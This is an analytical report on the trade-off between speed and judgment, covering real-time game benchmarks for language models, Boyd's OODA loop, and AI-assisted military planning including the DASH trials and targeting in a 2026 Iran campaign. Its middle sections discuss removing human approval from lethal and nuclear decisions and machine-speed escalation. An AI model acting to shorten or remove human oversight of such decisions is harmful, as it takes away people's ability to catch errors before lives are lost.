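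Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games. The player crosses a busy road in Freeway, eats short-lived apples in Snake, and shares a kitchen with a scripted partner in Overcooked. One agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to plan several moves at a time. The other used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one move per update. The table shows their average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved.

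| Tokens per update | Approximate time | Planning agent (R1) | Reactive agent (V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The planning agent's score was twice the reactive agent's when the interval was 16,000 tokens, but less than a third of it at 8,000. The model, R1, was the same throughout, but at the shorter intervals the game had changed by the time it finished planning. The reactive agent struggled when the game was harder. With the interval fixed at 8,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy settings to 0.15 on the hard ones.

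### A wargame played both ways

In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models compete in STAR, their two-player wargame benchmark. Each side commands identical units on a 15-by-15 grid of hexagons, sees only part of the map, and wins by destroying the enemy. In the turn-based version, the models have unlimited time to think. In the real-time version, each model observes and gives orders as often as it can while its opponent does the same.

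Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first of 14 in the turn-based version and won all its games. In the real-time version, it came 17th of 18 and won 21% of its games.

Two closely related versions of Qwen3-30B allow a cleaner comparison. The "thinking" version reasons at length, while the "instruct" version answers directly. In the turn-based table, the thinking version ranked seventh and the instruct version 11th. In the real-time table, the thinking version ranked 13th and the instruct version second. Their standard Elo ratings imply that the thinking version would win about 62% of turn-based games between the two, but only 33% of real-time games.

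These percentages compare the twins within each table. Ratings aren't comparable across the tables, because a rating measures a model against the other entrants, and only nine models entered both. GLM-4.6, for example, was rated 1,099 in the turn-based version and 1,181 in real time, but it didn't necessarily play better with less time to think, because it faced different opponents, some of which had become much weaker. The order of the nine shared models is a somewhat safer guide, and in that order Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to eighth.

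Li and colleagues also found that the instruct version of Qwen3-30B took 492 actions per game, while the thinking version took 95. The instruct version had errors in 31% of its commands, compared with 19% for the thinking version, but even without the failed commands it carried out more than four times as many orders. AlphaStar gained almost nothing when DeepMind raised its limit above 132 actions a minute, but these models act so rarely that each extra order can still be valuable.

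Taking more actions did not guarantee a higher finish, however. GLM-4.6 took only 178 actions per game and finished slightly ahead of the instruct version, though the gap was within the margin of error. Kimi's instruct version overtook its thinking version in real time but still finished only 15th. Li and colleagues credit part of GLM-4.6's success to the highly optimised servers that ran it. A language model's speed advantage therefore depends partly on its host and can change even if the model does not.

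### The same games, paused and live

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game. Models read a text description of the game and pick from a list of legal actions. Each command stays in force until the model's next answer arrives. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as flying a bird past 25 pipes.

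In a comparison of two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev took about half a second. Jev is a "decision model", built to score a list of options rather than write text.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (platforms) | 48.20 | 29.31 | 6.20 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 39.65 | 0.12 | 14.98 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 26.65 | 0.00 | 17.73 |
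| Temple (obstacles) | 43.91 | 25.70 | 0.63 | 10.86 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 41.59 | 0.10 | 8.63 |
| Bird (timing) | 33.20 | 6.93 | 2.00 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 28.31 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol made better choices in five of the six games when it had time, but it lost all six under time pressure. In Snake, its median response took 14 seconds, while the snake moved 21 squares. Its score in live Snake was equivalent to eating one piece of food every ten games.

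Jev lost about half its score when the clock ran, and its average dropped further, to 6.6, when the game ran at double speed. Among the models that answered in under a second, faster ones did not reliably score higher. The fastest took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. Once a model was fast enough to take part, the quality of its choices mattered more than additional speed.

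Average response times can also be misleading, because a single slow answer at the wrong moment can end a game. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a model built for speed, usually answered in under a second, but in Mario one response in twenty took more than 13 seconds.

### Thinking between games

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to teach the fast one. Jev first played ten practice tasks of each type under the live clock. GPT-6.1-sol studied the failures, went back to saved positions, and tried other moves with the game paused or slowed. It then drafted short instructions, Jev tried them at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised them. Jev kept new instructions only if they raised its score on ten further tasks. The final scores came from another ten tasks not used earlier in the process.

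The instructions were mostly simple, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before trying to jump again, or keeping an escape route in Snake rather than chasing food into a dead end. After two rounds, Jev's live average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The underlying model had not changed, and GPT-6.1-sol gave no help during the scored games. The whole process cost about $24 in fees.

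This is judgment made in advance and applied at speed, much as a person practises an emergency drill to get the hard thinking done beforehand. It only works for situations the teacher can foresee. Jev also still scored well below the 43.85 that GPT-6.1-sol achieved with the clock paused.

When GPT-6.1-sol only thought about the failures and wrote one round of instructions, without any practice, Jev scored 13.08, slightly less than with no new instructions. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, adding only the student's gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. Some of the gain may come from the larger number of practice games in the fuller versions.

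The same instructions helped three other models without further adjustment. StartLux 4B improved the most, from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B got worse in two games. All these tests used the games for which GPT-6.1-sol had written the instructions, so they don't show that the instructions would help in a new game. Pan and colleagues also warn that a fast model can repeat a harmful instruction many times before a person intervenes.

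### Thinking during the game

A slow model can also advise a fast one while the game is running. In an agent called AgileThinker, Wen and colleagues let R1 plan continuously while V3 chose the moves. V3 received the latest state of the game and could read R1's unfinished reasoning, so it didn't have to wait for a complete plan. AgileThinker scored 0.89 at 32,000 tokens per update and still scored 0.58 at 4,000, where R1 alone had fallen to 0.05. Running two models at once takes more computing power.

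Simply cutting a reasoning model short worked badly. When Wen and colleagues forced R1 to stop thinking after 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.01, far below the model that did not reason at length. R1 had learned to reason without a deadline, and its unfinished reasoning often contained no usable move.

Schneider and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the clock running. They made three changes to the usual training:

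- the game kept moving during training, so the model experienced the cost of being late;
- each new state of the game appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, so it could change its mind;
- training began with 1,600 tokens per update and tightened gradually to the interval used in the test.

They compared this agent with two others, one trained with the clock paused and one trained to answer within a fixed limit equal to the update interval. The table shows how the agents did on a version of the road-crossing game Frogger that none of them had trained on, in which the frog had to cross the traffic and come back.

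| Training | Tokens per update | Won | Made a fatal move | Hit while still thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused clock | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Paused clock | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Live clock, all three changes | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Live clock, all three changes | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

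A shortage of time can cause fatal moves as well as delays. The agent with a fixed limit hardly ever made a fatal move when it had 400 tokens, but at 50 tokens it answered on time by thinking less and made bad choices as a result. Counting fatal moves as failures of judgment and delays as failures of speed therefore doesn't reveal how much of a loss is due to speed. To measure that, an experimenter has to change the clock and compare the scores.

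Most of the benefit came from training under the live clock. On the Snake tasks used in training, with 50 tokens per update, that change alone raised the average reward from 0.02 to 0.55 out of 1. Adding new states during the reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually tightening the clock raised it to 0.85. Some of the slowness of today's reasoning models therefore comes from training that didn't penalise delay. It is uncertain how much of this slowness training could remove in larger models, since Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games.

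### How far simple games generalise

An experiment with another kind of game gives good evidence that delay itself causes the losses. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shooting game and added artificial delays to one unchanged model, Qwen 3.5 27B. Its average score fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.29 with a quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three.

A slower model can still win if its judgment is good enough. In a contest to be the last survivor, Gemini-3.1 Pro took about 3.2 seconds to answer and GPT-5.4 about 1.5. Gemini's score dropped from 0.82 with the clock stopped to 0.54 when the game updated every 40 milliseconds, still higher than GPT-5.4's 0.33. But when four copies of Gemini had to collect coins together under fire, running the clock cut their score from 0.78 to 0.04, while a simple rule-based bot scored about a third whether the clock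 ran or not.

Delay hardly hurts performance in some games. *OmniGameArena* (2026) describes a test that pauses the game while a model thinks, then advances it by the model's thinking time before carrying out the chosen action. GPT-5.5 did worse under this rule than when the game paused without advancing afterward, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better.

Whether speed or judgment matters more can also depend on the task. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran models of different sizes in Street Fighter and in a trading simulation that gave quicker traders better prices. In Street Fighter, a small model that answered in 195 milliseconds did best. An even smaller model answered in 142 milliseconds, but the extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second, and the model made worse choices. In trading, the largest model made the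 most money although it took 713 milliseconds to answer. A model half its size answered in 386 milliseconds and lost 7%. At higher numerical precision, the same smaller model ran more slowly but lost only 3%. The simulation covered two shares on a single day, so the exact returns mean little, but the result illustrates how speed can multiply the losses from bad decisions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a compromise in which a fast model handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model.

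Better reasoning probably also loses value in other settings when the world changes faster than a model can answer. The exact crossover points don't carry over, because they depend on the game, the default action, the servers and the model, and AI companies keep making models faster. Most of the games also make perception easy by describing the scene in text. When Li and colleagues gave the instruct version of Qwen3-30B a visual counterpart, it made far fewer spatial errors but took 200 actions per game instead of 492.

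The largest gap is that these experiments compare models with other models or scripted bots, not with people. A model that needs 19 seconds to respond is far too slow to play Mario, but it would still read and answer a twenty-page insurance claim long before a human clerk finished the first page.

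## The military argument for tempo and its critics

Military writers argue about speed mostly from history and theory, because nobody can rerun a war at a different speed. Much of the argument goes back to John Boyd, who taught air combat in the US Air Force and helped design the F-15 and F-16 fighters. After retiring in 1975, Boyd spent years on a set of briefings about why armies win and lose. The best-known idea in them is the OODA loop, which models decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

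### How a faster side confuses a slower one

Boyd began with dogfights. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent, so that its pilot could switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another. An enemy who copies a left turn a moment too late is answering a manoeuvre that has already ended. Boyd (2018), in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a collection of slides that Air University Press published two decades after his death, extended the idea to whole armies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

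1. One side observes, orients, decides and acts in less time than the other.
2. It therefore changes the situation again before the slower side has responded to the last change.
3. The slower side's actions fit a situation that no longer exists.
4. Its commanders can't form a picture that matches events, so they overreact to some threats and underreact to others.

Boyd called this getting inside the adversary's loop. A side can do it by shortening its own cycle or by lengthening the enemy's, for instance with decoys and false reports that take time to sort out. His examples included the German invasion of France in 1940 and the Mongols, who were often outnumbered but seemed to their enemies to come out of nowhere and be everywhere. He also noted that Napoleon's soldiers marched at 120 steps a minute when the standard was 70.

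### Why Boyd put understanding first

Boyd thought orientation was the most important part of the loop because it shapes what people notice, decide and do. Orientation was his term for the picture of the world that people form from their culture, their experience and what is happening around them. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026), a new edition of a 1980s briefing, he called it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point where a commander concentrates effort.

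He also warned against speed by itself. Rapid and varied action without harmony between units leads to "confusion, disorder and ultimately to chaos". If every unit reacts within minutes but each has a different idea of what is going on, the army will mostly confuse itself. Harmony without speed and variety, however, makes a force rigid and predictable.

The briefing was partly a complaint about technology. After failures such as the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, US officials had asked for more sensors, computers, displays and satellites, all tied into one system. Boyd instead wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they could understand each other with few words. That would also save time, because subordinates would not have to wait for detailed orders.

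One of his cases shows why a headquarters needs an accurate picture of the battle before speed can help it. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish listened in on his subordinates' radio networks as well as reading their reports. This once allowed him to correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a brigadier's headquarters. A faster headquarters with the same false impression would have sent out the wrong orders sooner.

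Boyd's theory therefore contains both a speed advantage and a judgment advantage, and he thought each helps produce the other. Fast action disrupts the enemy's understanding, and people who understand a situation well can often act without deliberating. According to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, his final sketch of the loop, from 1995, puts orientation at the centre, with a direct path from it to action.

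Most readers kept the simpler version. Polk noted in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that the US Marine Corps adopted the fuller theory, but most of the services used only the four steps to describe command and control. The operations research society INFORMS (2010) gave the usual oversimplification as "the shorter OODA loop always wins."

### The case for machine speed

The modern argument for AI in command relies heavily on that simplified version. It has four steps:

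1. AI shortens the time between observing and acting.
2. The side with the shorter cycle wins.
3. Waiting for a person's approval sets a minimum length for the cycle.
4. States that want to win will therefore stop waiting for approval, and their rivals will have to do the same.

In March 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, promised that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare (quoted in Altmann and Sauer 2017, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*). But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete.

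Official American and Chinese publications have since endorsed faster decisions, but not the last step. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) describes two from 2022. The US Department of Defense's report on Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, proposed using AI to interpret information so that American forces could decide faster than their adversaries. Researchers writing in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, predicted that AI would automate the OODA loop for autonomous weapons and that machines would increasingly replace human observation and judgment. They also stressed training and the connection between people and machines. Their newspaper article is weaker evidence of policy than a formal doctrine would be.

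For nuclear weapons, however, the United States and China have both promised to keep humans in control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) recounts that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

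### How much of the cycle AI can shorten

AI can save a great deal of time processing information. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, began by using AI to help monitor video from drones, which produce more footage than people can watch. AI could also save hours for a staff that takes half a day to write a plan.

Jim Storr, a British officer, estimated that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to execute it. If those steps followed one another, software that planned instantly would shorten the 36-hour cycle by only a third. But divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster than every 36 hours because they kept observing and adjusting while they acted, and Storr argued from this that there is no loop for an enemy to get inside.

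The hunt for nuclear-armed submarines shows how physical delays add up. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists the steps: searchers must detect an object, establish that it is a missile submarine, keep track of its position and bring a weapon within range. This can take hours or days. Software could speed up the identification and send out an aircraft sooner, but the aircraft still has to get there while the submarine moves, and radio signals travel poorly under water. Some weapons are also slow. Russia's planned nuclear torpedo, Status-6, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland, even at its reported top speed of 70 knots.

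Political decisions also have their own pace. A company of soldiers may take a bridge in an hour, while its government needs a week to decide whether to cross the river. Boyd expected this and wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that the faster rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones, or the whole force loses its coherence.

AI therefore saves the largest share of the cycle when deciding takes most of the time and the weapon reaches its target almost at once. This is true of cyberattacks, radio jamming and close-range drone fights, but not of an invasion.

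### Whether the faster side wins

Boyd's historical examples don't settle the question, because he chose them to illustrate a theory and the winners usually had other advantages. One example compares the American F-86 fighter with the Soviet-built MiG-15 in the Korean War. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, puts the American kill ratio against MiGs at ten to one, but many of the American pilots were veterans of the Second World War. After the Gulf War of 1991, commanders and news presenters credited the victory to getting inside the enemy's decision cycle, but the American-led coalition also had better weapons and control of the air.

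Johnson reports that critics consider Boyd's theory too abstract to test and short of empirical support, and that its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy. That is a reasonable defence of Boyd, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to design weapons on the principle that the shorter cycle wins, because an analogy can't show how much advantage a shorter cycle gives.

Li and colleagues ran a live wargame with language models in which some strong but slow players fell in the rankings. This comes closer to testing the argument for tempo, but the game had no supply lines or governments.

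A simple model shows how speed and understanding might combine. Suppose a side reads the situation correctly with probability q, and that T hours pass between its observation and the effect of its action. Important changes happen at random, on average once every τ hours. The chance that the action fits the situation when it takes effect is then

P = q × e^(−T/τ)

The table uses invented numbers, with an important change every 12 hours on average.

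| Time to decide | Time to carry out | Chance of reading the situation correctly | Chance that the action fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 90% | 33% |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 90% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 6 hours | 90% | 55% |
| 1 minute | 6 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 90% | 90% |

Cutting the time to decide from six hours to one adds 17 percentage points, but cutting it further to one minute adds less than five, because carrying out the order still takes six hours. A side that decides in a minute but misreads the situation half the time does slightly worse than one that decides in six hours and is right nine times in ten.

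The model also supports Boyd's main point that speed can make an opponent's good judgment useless. If the faster side acts so often that important changes come every six hours instead of every 12, the slow side's chance of taking a fitting action drops from 33% to 12%, even though its people and procedures have not changed.

The model leaves out whether each side's picture of the situation is accurate and whether the enemy sets traps. A faster side gets more attempts in a day, which helps if its picture is right but multiplies its mistakes if the picture is wrong. If a system always reacts to the same signal in the same way, an opponent can fake the signal, and the faster the system reacts, the less time anyone has to notice the trick. This is one reason Boyd wanted variety as well as speed.

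### Can a machine supply the orientation?

Johnson doubts that AI can form the kind of picture Boyd had in mind. He argues that a system trained on past data will struggle in war, where data are scarce, opponents lie and events seldom repeat. He also thinks automating even small tactical decisions makes people more important, because a minor action can have strategic consequences that the software was not designed to assess.

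Johnson wrote in 2022 that machines lack the human ability to reason through new situations. AI agents have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but this weakens his general claim about machines more than his warning about war. A mathematical problem stays the same while the agents work on it, and they can check whether a proof is correct. A commander faces people who change their behaviour once they notice that someone has understood it, and may not learn for months whether an assessment was right.

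His other argument concerns values, and it holds even if the software improves. He asks which interests justify sacrificing soldiers' lives, and at what point a state should step back from a crisis. He draws on Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), which divides decisions into prediction (working out what is likely to be true) and judgment (deciding what matters). Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that human judgment becomes more valuable when AI makes prediction easier.

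Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" differently from the way it is used for game agents, where better judgment means choosing better actions towards a given goal. A chess program that beats every human has excellent judgment in the game-agent sense but none in theirs, because people gave it the goal of winning.

Johnson describes an AI assistant that NATO's transformation command and a team at Johns Hopkins University have been developing to help decide which casualties should receive care first. Software could estimate each person's chance of survival within seconds, but someone has to decide whether a badly injured civilian should come before a soldier with a lighter wound. Officials can settle that question months earlier, and the software can then apply their rule at full speed. The difficulty comes when a question comes up that nobody settled in advance.

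### When approval takes too long

Whether human approval slows a force down depends on what the person has to approve. In the example with six hours to carry out an order, adding five minutes for a commander to check it lowers the chance of a fitting action by less than half a percentage point. A defence against mortar shells has only seconds to respond, so a five-minute check would make it useless. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defensive weapons can already fire at incoming missiles and shells without waiting for a person.

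As a middle course, a person can approve a plan, an area and a time limit instead of each shot. This removes most of the delay, but the person approves the attack before knowing exactly what the weapon will find.

Faster machines can also give people more time to decide. Suppose a nuclear missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need ten minutes to confirm the launch, the country's leaders have 20 left, but if software confirms it in one minute, they have 29. Horowitz and colleagues make this argument for automation in early warning, and Horowitz adds that the extra time could allow more deliberate thinking. The benefit depends on the software being reliable and the leaders using the time to think, and it is lost if they let the software start the response as well.

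### What happens when both sides are fast

Horowitz and colleagues observe that reacting at machine speed may help a country deter an attack, but if its rival does the same, both may be worse off, because neither gains a lead and both have less time to think. Either side could also be defeated quickly. Sullivan reports in *NTI Seminar*, an account of a talk by Horowitz, that the fear of losing at machine speed could lead leaders of nuclear-armed countries to automate a first strike.

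This fear is central to Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019). According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of a talk on the same subject, Horowitz analysed the greater speed of autonomous weapons separately from the reduction in human control. Speed can cause trouble even if every weapon works as intended. A government that expects to lose a conventional war in hours may prepare to launch its nuclear missiles on the first warning, or authorise local commanders to fire. Both steps make it harder to correct a mistake, and the government may take them in peacetime because of what it thinks the enemy's machines can do.

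Faster weapons also leave less time to correct unintended escalation. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Accidental escalation comes from an act the state never intended, as when a drone malfunctions and fires. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that crosses a line the state did not know about. A commander might order an attack on an enemy radar without knowing that the radar is also used to warn of nuclear attack. In both cases a government needs time to find out what happened and explain it before the other side retaliates.

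Altmann and Sauer describe how this could go wrong with swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. In a crisis, two countries might station swarms close together. Each swarm's software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, because waiting could mean losing the drones. If one swarm's software misidentified sunlight glinting off metal as a rocket's flame, that swarm might take evasive action or fire. The other would respond, and fighting could begin before anyone in either capital knew about it.

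They support the scenario with accidents involving civilian software. In 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply until automatic safeguards suspended trading. These accidents are good evidence that two programs can produce a result neither owner wanted. States have no equivalent safeguard, because no authority can stop two armies the way a stock exchange can stop all trading at once.

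The analogy is much weaker evidence of how likely a military version is. Designers can build weapons that do not return fire on the first sign of attack, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the danger applies mainly when both sides have such swarms. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war in history, although accidents have often raised tensions. The best-known near miss came in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Such Cold War false alarms are reassuring only when people have time to doubt the machine, as they did when missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

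By 2026, Horowitz was presenting both sides. He wrote that there was no empirical evidence yet to decide between them, because countries had only begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces. He also noted that some arguments that this is dangerous depend on governments acting against their own wish to control escalation.

### Whether rivals will remove the human

If removing the human from the loop gives one side an edge, each country fears being the only one to hold back, even though both would be safer if both did. Altmann and Sauer expect countries to adopt autonomous weapons anyway. Autonomy consists mainly of software, which people can copy or steal, and civilian industry already produces many of the sensors and processors. Once a leading military power deploys such weapons, others can follow much more cheaply than they could build nuclear bombs.

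The trap depends on the earlier steps of the argument. Where transport or politics sets the pace, removing the human gains very little. Even where it gains a lot, a country has to weigh the gain against the damage its own system might do by mistake. Horowitz gives this second point the most weight, arguing that militaries want weapons that work and generals dislike losing control of them. In 2016 Robin Rand, the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it might carry nuclear weapons.

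Horowitz argues that countries are most likely to accept the risk if they doubt their second-strike capability, or ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial precedent. According to most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Fear of losing the leadership in a first strike led the Soviets to automate a good deal of the process, but people still made the final decision.

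Horowitz expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first and, after some failures, too little. The pressure to remove people could therefore be strongest while the systems are least reliable. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but it also warns that believing in one could lead countries to cut corners on testing.

Rivals could also agree to keep people involved. Altmann and Sauer recommend a treaty that bans weapons from choosing and attacking targets without human control. They admit that inspectors would struggle to enforce it, since an owner could switch a drone from remote control to autonomy by changing a software setting minutes after an inspection. Their solution is to put a secure recorder in every weapon to store what its sensors detected and what its operators ordered. After a suspicious attack, an international body could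 examine the encrypted records. Horowitz proposes a more modest agreement to share information about deployed autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the US and Soviet navies to prevent incidents at sea.

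## Speed and decision quality in military trials and in the 2026 Iran campaign

The argument for speed assumes that AI can make planning faster without making the plans worse. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments that measured both speed and quality. Months later, the United States used AI to help plan thousands of strikes on Iran. The war has produced many figures on speed but few on quality, and people still disagree about what went wrong when a missile hit a primary school.

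### The DASH experiments

In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, the Air Force compared plans from military staff with plans from AI tools on simulated problems in directing aircraft and weapons. After the first experiment, the Air Force said AI had sped up planning sevenfold without making more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

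For DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the project, told reporters that human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan and delivered a set of options about 120 times sooner. The second figure matters more to a commander who needs only one good plan.

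Some of the machine plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gave a more positive official account, in which the tools were about as accurate as the staff. In one case 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%. The two accounts are compatible, since the staff may have made just as many errors.

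Checking for subtle errors can use up much of the time that a fast tool saves. If each plan takes a minute to check, writing and checking ten machine plans takes about ten minutes, compared with 19 minutes for three human plans, so the machine's 120-fold lead shrinks to less than twofold. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute each, one person would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output.

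DASH-3, in September 2025, used harder problems and added Canadian and British staff. Its tasks ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported the results that the Air Force has publicised most.

| Experiment | Planner | Time | Share of plans that were viable |
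|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Human staff | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | No percentage given |
| DASH-2 | AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with staff; 70% in one case |
| DASH-3 | Human staff | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| DASH-3 | Best AI tool | Under a minute | 97% |

### Problems with the DASH-3 comparison

The 97% comes from the best of at least six tools, while the 48% describes the staff in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results inflates its score. If six equally good tools each had an 85% chance of writing a viable plan, and each wrote 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93%. Such luck can't explain a 49-point gap, but a buyer should expect somewhat less than 97% from the same tool next time. Henley gave no scores for the other tools.

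The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the company behind the winning tool had converted them into a form its software could use. The human staff had to absorb the documents themselves, and they often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.

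The organisers had created that pressure on purpose. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said they took the staff out of their comfort zone and gave them an hour to solve problems that spanned several kinds of warfare. Most of the staff had trained for air operations, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The tools had no military experience, but the unfamiliar data probably hurt the staff more because much of their skill lies in knowing the real systems.

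The Air Force organised the experiment, judged which plans were viable and published the results. Its account omits how the evaluators defined viability, how many plans they judged and whether they knew which ones came from software. The result would be more convincing if independent judges had evaluated the plans without knowing the source of each.

DASH-3 also did not show whether the tools had overcome the weakness the general described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. A tool that still chose the wrong sensor for fog might not have lost points.

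Despite these problems, the best tool clearly did better at this task under this deadline. It is less certain that it had better judgment. Staff who could spend a day with the documents open might produce far more viable plans, in which case most of the tool's lead in quality would come from reading and recalling 20 pages faster than people can. If their score stayed near 48%, the tool would have better judgment. The Air Force has published no such comparison.

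Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that units can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

### Thousands of targets in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American side of a joint campaign with Israel, began on February 28, 2026. US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days (The Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*).

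Much of the planning went through the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir developed from the Pentagon's earlier project for analysing drone video. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, described how it works:

1. It combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets and ranks them by importance.
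3. It suggests which unit should strike each target, with which weapons and from which direction.
4. After a strike, it reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, ran inside Maven. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classifies both as decision support systems rather than weapons, because they advise people who then decide whether to strike.

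Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or even days, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In a video briefing that Klare quotes, Cooper used "seconds" to describe how quickly the tools sift data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that he also promised in that briefing that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement doesn't show how long those decisions take. After software sorts the intelligence in seconds, an officer could take an hour to approve the target or approve it just as quickly.

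The savings in labour may be larger than the gain in firepower. CSET reports that several years before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Cooper described the opening of the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If those comparisons are roughly right, a hundredfold reduction in staff accompanied a twofold increase in strikes. The supply of aircraft, missiles and crews probably limited the attack more than planning did.

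### What the strike counts reveal about review

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people can review targets at once and can start long before the war. The average time available per target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. The table shows this average for the first day's 1,000 targets under hypothetical staffing levels.

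| Reviewers and working time | Total hours of review | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, one 12-hour shift | 240 | 14 minutes |
| 200 people, one 12-hour shift | 2,400 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 50 people, 30 eight-hour days before the war | 12,000 | 12 hours |

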